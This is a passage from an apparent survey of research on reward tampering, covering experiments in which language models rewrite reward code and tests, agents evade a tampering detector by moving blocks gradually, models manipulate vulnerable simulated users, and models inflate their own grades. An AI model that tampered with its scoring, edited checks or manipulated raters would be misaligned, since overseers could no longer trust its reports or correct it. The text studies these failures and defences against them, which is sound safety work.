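Leo Gao's reply, *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, accepts Turner's main claim but rejects the reassurance some readers might take from it. Gao distinguishes the learning algorithm from the policy it produces. The algorithm searches for policies that would have received high reward. When the agent is embedded, these possible policies include some that change the world as intended, some that change the reward function, and some that set the register where the reward is stored or even make a particular transistor misfire. None of them has to value "reward" as such, since each can be described as pursuing some physical state of the world.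 But the policies that tamper get the highest reward, so Gao expects a sufficiently powerful search to tend to choose them.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid fits Gao's description. Each of the three objects can contribute at most 1, so the highest possible reward is 3, and only a policy that flips a setting can reach it. An algorithm that tries every move often enough will find that policy, but a robot with a disk full of files may never write to the relevant one during training.

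A commenter on Gao's post makes a similar objection. Training can reinforce only what a policy actually does, so each update depends on the existing policy, and ranking all possible policies does little to predict which one training will reach. Gao answers that an algorithm could use a model of the world to choose which policies to try, instead of making small changes to its current one. Gao also suggests that the simplest policy that fits the training might be one that pursues the number in the register. The commenter doubts that arguments from simplicity can predict how neural networks behave.

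The pseudonymous writer gwern rejects Turner's claim more directly, saying that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports this objection and asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the matter.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent's beliefs about its goal can lead it to tamper with its reward. It considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from observations. Suppose a high reward arrives whenever the floor is clean. The agent could conclude that its designers want a clean floor, or that they want the reward to be sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, so the agent has a reason to interfere with the reward. This argument concerns agents that form beliefs about their goal and plan accordingly. It leaves open whether ordinary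 training produces such agents, which Turner disputes.

Turner and Gao disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Turner mainly describes what training is likely to reinforce, while Gao describes which policies score highest. Tampering becomes likely under both accounts if the agent tries it early and it works. Language models may be especially prone to this, since they have usually read about reward functions and test scripts before reinforcement learning begins.

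### Language models and their scoring code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (June 2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it a new kind of task, with access to a copy of the code that was supposed to compute its reward. It rewrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

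Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate this as weak positive evidence. They consider it important that the behaviour persisted after both retraining on honest conduct and harmlessness training. But they point out that such a curriculum may never arise naturally, so the experiment shows that a model can generalise from small cheats to reward tampering, not how often this would happen. The low count is also compatible with Turner's view, since the model had an obvious opportunity to tamper and almost always ignored it.

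The most direct recent experiment uses no curriculum and lets models alter the real training reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A model received 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 if the code passed every test. Wu and Tang also let the models replace the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told them to do so.

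Both models went through the same three phases of training across five random seeds. During roughly the first ten steps, many answers replaced the test function with one that still contained real checks, which the models' own programs failed. The models then mostly stopped replacing it and tried to solve the problems, with limited success. After about 25 steps they went back to replacing the test function, now with code that could not fail, and successful tampering came to dominate the rest of training.

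Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but it may have been more innocent. Programmers often add tests to their solutions, which would produce much the same result, and a model could do this without aiming to raise its reward. If so, training turned an ordinary habit into tampering because one version of the habit led to high reward. This would fit both sides of the dispute, since training strengthened something the models already did, as Turner's account requires, and ended at the kind of policy Gao expected.

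Further experiments suggest that the models' return to tampering depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to tampering, though the other model did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to tampering sooner. Reward earned honestly also delays the switch in Ring and Orseau's delusion-box model.

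The researchers also looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal activity. They used pairs of everyday sentences to derive a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. This pattern separated tampering answers from other answers with a score of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Patterns for unrelated features such as verbosity scored between 51 and 57. A pattern associated with deception tracked tampering less consistently. This is some evidence that the models treated the edits as shortcuts, but it does not show that they represented reward as a goal.

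Wu and Tang gave the models this access deliberately and acknowledge that denying it would usually be simpler than correcting the behaviour. Their experiment is good evidence about what reinforcement learning can do when scoring code is writable. It doesn't show how often companies leave scoring code writable by mistake, or how models much larger than these would behave.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment at Meta that used somewhat larger models and a less direct attack. The researchers trained four open models on documents about how testing software works, and then on difficult programming tasks. All four learned to submit files that made the software report that a wrong program had passed. The scoring program loaded and ran whatever the models submitted, so they could change how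 it worked without editing it. In a separate version, where the prompt described the tricks, forbidding them delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it.

Hu and colleagues then showed other models submissions from one of the trained models as examples. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed cheats in 84.9% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The models had no reward to gain in the exercise, so these figures measure imitation rather than reward-seeking.

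*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 more ordinary tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs. The prompt did not mention grading. Overall exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates cover six categories of exploit, and tampering with scoring code is only part of one of them, the tampering category. Two other categories, skipping required steps and using leaked information, made up 55% of exploits, which leaves 45% for the remaining four. Tampering was the leading category for OpenAI's o3, whose overall exploit rate was 11.8%.

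Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the one trained mainly on examples. Their training also differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to reinforcement learning alone. When models explained their exploits, they tended to present them as sensible ways to save effort. One model considered changing how a benchmark measured speed and called the change "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". Such explanations suggest an attempt to finish the job more than a desire for reward, but a model's stated reasoning may not match what produced its action.

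Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the difference between altering a score and altering how a system computes it. They used a language model to audit records from four self-improving agent systems and flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. In DGM, 30% concerned recording, which includes changes to logs as well as to scores. Some early edits also survived selection, and the final best HyperAgents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits from their ancestors.

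The percentages of flagged iterations may be too high, because the auditor wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits in tests. If every edit carried that risk independently, a change containing ten harmless edits would be flagged about 48% of the time. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than the test edits, which were deliberately similar to tampering, but the true rates could still be well below the reported ones.

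Preventing a false score from counting is easier than estimating how often agents try to produce one. Atinafu and Cohen let agents built on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, improve machine-learning programs in a workspace that also contained the evaluation script. The agents altered the evaluation in half of the episodes without being told to. That figure pools two agent designs in equal numbers, so it could arise if one design always edited the script and the other never did. When the experimenters calculated the score with an untouched copy outside the workspace, none of the edits affected it. With this safeguard, the median run took about 25% to 31% longer.

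In the causal diagram, the outside copy removes the arrow from the agent's action to the settings that determine its reward. The agent can still rewrite the script in its workspace, but the score no longer depends on that script. This protection works only if the designers can finalize a complete scoring rule before the agent starts work.

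## Learned reward models and self-grading

Designers can finalise a scoring rule in advance only if they can write down what they want, and for many tasks they can't. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning the rule from people instead. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from the feedback what the user wants, and the agent trains on the model's scores, all at the same time. Freezing the model once it seems good enough would make it easier to protect, but an agent can then learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In an experiment on Atari video games that the paper describes, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. A user who is still giving feedback can correct such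 mistakes.

A reward model that has to keep changing is harder to guard than a fixed program. Any difference between a fixed program and its trusted copy means something has gone wrong, but a learned model changes with every round of feedback. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model gives low scores to rooms with papers on the desk, so the robot throws the papers away. The manager notices, relabels a few hundred photographs and retrains the model so that papers no longer lower the score. The robot could have written the same labels itself to avoid tidying. The retrained model might be byte-for-byte identical in both cases, so inspecting it would not show whether the change was a correction or a manipulation.

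Everitt and colleagues define feedback tampering as improper influence on the training or updating of a reward function. Under their test, the robot has tampered if the manager was relying on it to leave the labels alone. An investigator needs a history of the labels as well as a copy of the model to apply this test.

### Editing the model, choosing its data, influencing the person

An agent can change a reward model in three places, the most direct being the model itself. The robot could write new weights to the file or, as in one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical cases, design its own version of an update that the manufacturer normally supplies. This is much like rewriting a fixed reward program, and a secure record of who wrote to the file would reveal the change.

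That record would show nothing unusual if the robot only chose the data. Suppose it sends people well-lit photographs and holds back the dark ones. The raters label every picture truthfully and the authorised training routine does all the writing, yet the model never learns what dirt looks like in a dark corner. But choosing data isn't always improper. Leike and colleagues would like agents to help decide when they need feedback, since a user can't watch everything. An agent with that job has to choose which examples to send.

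Standard accuracy tests may miss corrupted data in a reward model's training set. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the preference labels used to train reward models of various sizes. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed accuracy, measured as how often the model picks the better of two answers. With half the labels corrupted, answers selected by the reward model were no better than answers picked at random, although the model's own scores kept rising.

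The agent can also influence the person who gives the feedback. The labels are then genuine and the training works as intended, but the person's judgement has changed. In another of Wu's experiments, people compared pieces of text and the experimenter secretly swapped their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which suggests that people can't be relied on to catch changes to their own feedback. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on a small sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

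Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the person's state of mind as a variable that the AI can change. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob dislikes the content at first and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. After three steps the total is

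−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, but once converted he would want it to do so always.

The numbers in the model don't show that the original Bob is right, even though it seems obvious that he is. If the content were exercise classes that Bob dreads at first and then comes to love, the model would be exactly the same, but many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not determine whose preferences should count. The trading game raises the same difficulty for reward functions, since it has the same states and rewards as the rocks-and-diamonds grid. In that case the designer can at least say which tiles hold the reward function, whereas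 in Bob's case somebody has to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

### Learning processes an agent can rig

We can avoid judging each change by asking whether the learning process gives the agent any control over what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R, given a complete history h of actions and observations. It also defines two properties that a good process should have.

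A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. If μ stands for a possible environment, this means

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all environments. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

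In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer from the first parent it asks. How this case is classified depends on what the child already believes each parent will say.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
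| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. With separate coin tosses, the parents may disagree. The career then depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the world settles it. The child still can't make banking more likely, because both parents are equally likely to name it. If the child knows what each parent will say, it can choose between their answers by choosing whom to ask.

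Suppose banking is worth 10, medicine is worth 1, and asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward whatever she says. In the last row of the table, asking the mother brings 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father brings 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking her leaves a banker with 9 instead of 10, and a doctor with 0 instead of 1. The child gives up reward by both standards to choose which one applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable, and that any riggable process can produce such behaviour if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

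A riggable process can also make an agent avoid learning. The researchers built a small grid in which an agent could visit either parent, collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), with each step costing 0.1. Until it asked, its reward was an equal mix of the two functions. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither and go straight for the money, which gave it

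0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9

The agent received −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, when it could have received 0.9. A cleaning robot does much the same thing when it avoids a manager it expects to correct it.

An agent can still manipulate a reward-learning process that is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its colour, and it gets reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets reward if the other colour wins. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded colour, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

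These definitions classify whole learning processes and do not identify which updates are corrections. They also conflict with the reason for using a learned reward model. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this only if its designers work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

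### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. One is direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact about the world and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The designer supplies a prior, the initial probability of each candidate function, and a likelihood, the probability of each piece of feedback if a given candidate is the intended one. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as feedback arrives and chooses actions with the highest expected reward under those probabilities.

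Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the manager wants papers left on the desk. According to its likelihood, a manager who wants this will say "leave them" with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't will say it with probability 0.1. If the manager says "leave them", the robot's new probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose the robot first pressures the manager so heavily that either kind would say "leave them" with probability 0.9. Both terms in the denominator become 0.45, and the probability stays at 0.5. The robot learns nothing from the answer, so it has no reason to pressure the manager into giving a convenient one.

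In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. They need three assumptions for this:

- The feedback does not affect the rest of the world except through the agent's actions.
- The intended reward function does not influence how the world changes, so feedback about it carries no other useful information.
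- The rewards do not depend on the feedback itself.

If the manager's comments also determine whether a human cleaner comes on Friday, the first assumption fails and the robot has another reason to influence them.

The likelihood is the weakest part of the method. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't check the likelihood against experience, and the designer has to get it right. A common choice assumes that users act roughly rationally to get what they want, which isn't true of a user the agent has pressured. With that likelihood, the robot would move to 0.9 after the coerced answer too. It wouldn't plan to exploit this as long as it used the same likelihood to predict the answer, because it wouldn't expect pressure to change the answer. But if engineers gave it a separate, more accurate model of how people respond to pressure, it could foresee the shift in its own beliefs,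 and the process would become riggable.

A wrong likelihood can also make the robot dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with a correct likelihood, the robot still has a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues note that this could extend to forcefully interrogating the user.

### The reward that would have been

The other method uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the function that was in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence what that function is. If it is told to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the function itself. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched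 the agent on, it can still write one, but it learns nothing by doing so about the function it is meant to maximise.

To apply the idea, the designer chooses a fixed safe policy that should have little effect on the user, such as going to the manager and waiting there. The agent learns how the user's feedback depends on events and predicts the reward function that the safe policy would have produced. It then maximises that function in the actual world. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent correctly predicts that the user would have rewarded diamonds if the agent had visited them.

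This method needs no hand-written likelihood, but the agent must be able to learn how feedback arises, and feedback must arise in the same way in the actual and the imagined world. Everitt and colleagues' conditions on side effects and outside information also apply. The results depend heavily on the choice of safe policy. In Armstrong and colleagues' grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. When the parents' answers were independent, an ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and earned 2.45 on average by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0. The choice of default favours the counterfactual agent in this comparison, since a default of visiting the father would have made his answer the correct one.

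The more serious failure involves corrections prompted by the agent's own actions. Suppose the robot scratches a wooden floor and the manager changes the reward model to penalise scratches. Under the safe policy the robot would have stood still, so nobody would have seen a scratch and the manager would have changed nothing. The agent may therefore ignore the correction, even though continuing feedback was meant to catch this sort of mistake.

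Carroll and colleagues find related problems with judging an AI by the preferences people would have had without it. This approach forgoes any improvement the AI could have made to those preferences, and it doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it will push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his preferences along the way even though it isn't aiming for a more lenient judge. The researchers compare eight objectives of this general kind and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

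### Decoupled approval

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) built a simulated 3D world in which every feedback signal passes through objects that the agent can move. For example, the distance between two blocks stores the current reward. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts every reading after that. The researchers can compare the value the system wrote with the value the agent reads, but they say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. They also treat a corrupted function and a corrupted output as equivalent if the agent receives the same feedback from both.

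*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test agents that learn from a supervisor's approval of individual actions. At each step, a decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose cleaning deserves approval of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken sees 1 for cleaning and 10 for the button, and learns to press the button. If a decoupled agent presses the button with probability p, its average feedback is

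question about cleaning: 1 + 10p

question about the button: 0 + 10p

Cleaning stays ahead by 1 no matter how often the agent presses the button. The guarantee requires the corruption to add the same amount to the feedback on every question, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only on questions about themselves. For example, a robot might persuade its manager to approve of persuasion.

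In the main task, collecting apples, a standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average true return of 1.0. The two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes, with returns of 13.7 and 11.9. An agent trained on secure feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Much of the improvement came from using approval for single actions, since agents that did this without decoupling tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. The approval came from a network already trained on the true reward, so the experiment tested whether agents resist tampering when they are given good feedback, not whether people could supply such feedback.

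The researchers also trained a network to detect tampering and penalised the standard agent whenever the network detected it. The detector had caught every tampering episode by an earlier agent, but an agent trained with this penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### A model that marks its own work

All these methods assume that the feedback comes from outside the agent. But language models increasingly evaluate their own answers during training, so the same network produces both the answer and the grade. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when such a grade becomes the reward. They use "wireheading" for any manipulation of the measurement process.

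They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model answered and an external measure of quality supplied the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the reward still came from the external measure.
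- In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was the reward.

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade counted.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average. The gap was still about 0.55 when the grades did not affect its reward, so more than half of the inflation did not depend on the reward.

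"Accuracy" here is a ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so some of the 0.55 may reflect a mismatch between the two scales rather than overconfidence. Higher grades also don't account for all of the extra 0.37 in the self-grade condition. If accuracy in the honest condition was near the control's 0.20, about 0.15 of the increase came from worse summaries.

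Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks, since the gap between self-assigned grades and accuracy was only about 0.20 for judging reviews. But the gap can never exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives itself full marks has a gap of 0.20, so the smaller figure need not mean a weaker tendency to inflate. They also report that Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, and suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but only the grade brought reward in this condition. Mistral may have stayed accurate simply because it could already add and nothing in the training changed that.

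Their proof that an optimal agent will inflate its grades is short. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action w that yields 1 is always available, and any honest action yields at most r on average, where r is below 1. The agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor of γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Choosing w forever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

and no policy can do better. Taking an honest action once and then behaving optimally is worth at most

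r + γ / (1 − γ)

The first value exceeds the second by 1 − r, which is positive, so the agent loses by grading honestly even once, no matter how much weight it gives future reward. This is like Ring and Orseau's delusion box when the agent is certain that the box exists.

The proof shows that honest grading is a mistake for such an agent, but it does not show that doing the task is a mistake. A good summary graded 1 earns the same reward as nonsense graded 1, so the agent is indifferent to the quality of its work. The argument also does not apply when honest work is certain to earn full marks, because r is then 1 and dishonest grading has no advantage.

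Africa and Ting caution that they studied only two fairly small models, three tasks and one very simple form of manipulation. Larger models might resist inflating their grades or inflate them more subtly. They also doubt that separating the grade from the reward will always be enough, because a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

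An inflated self-grade fits two of the labels, measurement and measurer. Each grade is a measurement, and a false one can be replaced by having someone else grade the summary. But training also adjusted the weights that produce the grades, so by the end the model would probably have given the same poor summary a higher grade than at the start. The model never edited itself, but the training routine changed the measurer by strengthening whatever had led to high grades.

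Everitt and colleagues' categories also allow both answers. If the reward function is only the line of code that copies the grade into the reward, it worked as written but received a false input. If it includes the network that turns a summary into a grade, the reward function changed.

Engineers could test how much training has changed the model's grading by having it grade other people's summaries when nothing depends on the result. If its grades are sensible, it can still judge quality and is inflating only its own marks, so an outside judge would be enough to give it accurate rewards. If it gives every summary full marks, its grading needs repair too. Engineers could restore its earlier weights, but that would also erase anything it had learned about writing summaries, because the same network writes and grades them.

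## Memory and beliefs

The cleaning robot uses its notes both as evidence and to decide what to do next, so one false note can do two kinds of damage. Suppose a note wrongly records that the robot mopped the kitchen at noon. The record is wrong, and because of it the robot goes to clean the hall instead. Correcting the note that evening fixes the record, but the kitchen has still been dirty all afternoon.

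The robot has no reason to falsify notes that its reward program never reads. So false memories are more likely to come from the robot's own careless summaries, or from something else that can write to the disk.

### Memories an agent can prove false

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider an extreme case in which the environment writes the agent's entire memory. At each step t the agent acts, and the environment replies with a complete history of actions and observations, oₜ, which becomes the agent's next memory:

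mₜ₊₁ = oₜ

If the environment does not tamper with the agent's memory, each memory consists of the previous one plus one new action and one new observation. Orseau and Ring call any other history counterfeit.

The agent has no second record to consult, but it does have its own policy, π. If the policy is deterministic, it gives exactly one sequence of actions for any sequence of observations. The agent can therefore run its policy on the observations it remembers and compare the result with the actions it remembers. The history is certainly counterfeit if

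remembered actions ≠ π(remembered observations)

If the robot's policy is to vacuum whenever it sees dirt, a memory of seeing dirt and driving to the charger must be false. The test doesn't show which part is false, since the robot may have seen a clean floor or may have vacuumed. It also misses any false observation that would have led to the same action. If the robot vacuums up both sand and crumbs, a false memory of seeing sand will pass the test when the robot saw crumbs.

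### How a forger passes the test

The simplest way to defeat the test is to make the agent forget. In Orseau and Ring's construction, the environment runs for N steps without tampering, deletes the last N/2 steps from the agent's memory, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. With N = 10, the agent remembers about 50 steps after 100 real ones, and the environment has tampered ten times. Every remembered action is still one the agent would have taken, because it chose each one based on its memory at the time. The process also reveals to the environment, without the agent's knowledge, how the agent acts after two different observations at the same point.

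An agent with a trustworthy clock could notice missing steps, so a forger has to invent a history of the right length. Whether this is possible depends on how predictable the agent is. The prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for guessing its next observation, is easy to fool. In a world that always shows 0, or one that always shows 1, its behaviour eventually settles into a pattern that an ordinary program can compute. An environment can store the early part of both histories, compute the rest, and switch the agent's memory from one to the other at every step. The agent can never detect the forgery from either history. The same method works on a reward-maximising agent in worlds where it stops exploring and settles into a routine.

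Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeking agent can be fooled only a finite number of times. If an environment could always predict the agent's next action, there could be a second environment that differed only in how it responded to actions the agent never took. The agent would never discover which of the two it was in, contradicting an earlier result that it eventually does. They present this as an argument, not a proof, because a forger might be able to turn one consistent history into another without predicting anything.

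Real machines do not have this protection. The agents in these arguments have unlimited computing power, and the knowledge-seeker is hard to predict partly because no program can compute everything it does. The cleaning robot is a program, so if its policy is deterministic, anyone with a copy and enough computing time can produce a record that will pass the robot's test by choosing some observations, running the robot on them and writing down the matching actions.

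An agent might try to encrypt its history so that nobody could forge it. Orseau and Ring point out that this works, at best, in environments that let the agent alter its own memory. An environment that only records each action followed by a 0 doesn't allow this. The cleaning robot can alter its memory by writing to its disk, but it has to store the key somewhere, and a program that can read the whole disk can also read the key. Encryption also doesn't stop anyone from restoring an older copy of the notes, which would still decrypt correctly.

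### A similar check in language models

The text of a conversation is a language model's record of what it has written, and whoever runs the model can insert words into that text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the unrelated word "bread" as a reply from Claude Opus 4.1. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange but added a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal activity from before the reply. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

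G. and Lindsey (2026) report a similar result for Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction*. In one case, they asked the model to choose any food and inserted an opening about haggis into its answer. Across five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its opening had been inserted. They then replaced the internal values it had stored while reading the question with values from a question that asked directly about the inserted subject, such as haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

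These models seem to compare the text with a stored trace of what they were about to write, which takes much less work than rerunning a policy on a whole history. The comparison fails if somebody changes the trace to match the text. It is also unreliable when the trace is intact. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised only 9% to 35% of inserted messages that contradicted its preferences, though it raised no false alarms. Orseau and Ring's test has a similar weakness, which they leave as an open question. If the environment can rewrite the agent's code as well as its memory, the agent will check its past against the wrong policy.

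### When a coin toss beats every fixed rule

Orseau and Ring also prove that an unreliable memory can make random behaviour better than any deterministic policy. Suppose an agent can go left or right. After each of the first two steps, the environment gives it the same memory, m₀, and no reward. The environment privately records the agent's second action and, from then on, gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. Whenever the agent repeats its second action, it gets no reward and the memory m₀ again.

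A deterministic agent always takes the same action when its memory is m₀. So it repeats its second action at the third step, gets m₀ back, and continues like this forever with an average reward of 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step picks the rewarded action half the time, so its average reward is 1/2.

With more actions, random choice does even better. If there are |A| actions, only one of them goes unrewarded, so an agent that chooses among them with equal probability averages

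1 − 1/|A|

The paper gives the average as 1/|A|, which is correct only for two actions. With ten actions, its construction yields 0.9, while the formula gives 0.1. The theorem still holds because both values are positive.

A fair coin isn't the best policy even with two actions, because the agent's memory after a rewarded step differs from m₀. Suppose the agent always goes left after a reward, but at m₀ goes right with probability 0.9. There is then a 90% chance that its second action was right. In that case it will sooner or later go left, receive a reward and keep going left, so its long-run average is 1. If its second action was left, it keeps losing the reward after each success and averages 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Its overall average is

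0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.47 ≈ 0.95

This agent needs randomness only when it can't tell from its memory which action to avoid. An agent with a reliable memory would not need randomness, since it could remember which action had failed and try the other.

However, random behaviour makes false memories harder to detect. A random policy could have produced many different sequences of actions from the same observations, so an unexpected action in memory proves that the memory is false only if the policy would never have taken that action.

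An agent that knows its memory may be false has to consider which worlds would have produced that memory. Orseau and Ring suggest judging each world by how often it produces the memory, with earlier steps counting more so that the total stays finite. Suppose successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A world that produces the memory at every step scores 1, and a world that produces it only at the third step scores 1/8. If both worlds seemed equally likely beforehand, the agent should now favour the first by eight to one. Different weights would give different odds, and Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no single correct choice.

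### Rewarding beliefs about the world

An agent that doubts its records has to act on its beliefs about the world. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes basing its reward on those beliefs as well. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from that belief. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

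An agent of this kind learns a predictive model of its world, which summarises what the agent has seen and done in a belief state. The reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the latest image. A robot that knows it has taped a picture over its lens will still believe that the floor is dirty, so it gets no reward for the picture.

Hibbard proves that this works in a small artificial world with three on/off variables. They follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes the wrong value in 1% of steps. The agent can observe two of the variables or replace those observations with values of its own. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses the third variable correctly. Real observations let it guess correctly 99% of the time. If it invents its observations, its accuracy eventually falls to 50%, so it chooses to keep the real ones.

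The proof depends on the 1% of steps that break the pattern. In a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern could keep guessing correctly without looking, so it would have no reason to prefer real observations. Hibbard answers that our universe is never completely predictable. That seems right, but the strength of the incentive still depends on how quickly the agent's beliefs go out of date, and a robot looking after an empty, sealed room would lose very little by covering its lens.

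### The stored belief and the model that updates it

Belief-based rewards make tampering with the camera less useful and tampering with the agent's beliefs more useful. The robot stores its belief state in one file and its predictive model in another. Changing either can change the reward, even if the floor, the camera and the reward program stay the same.

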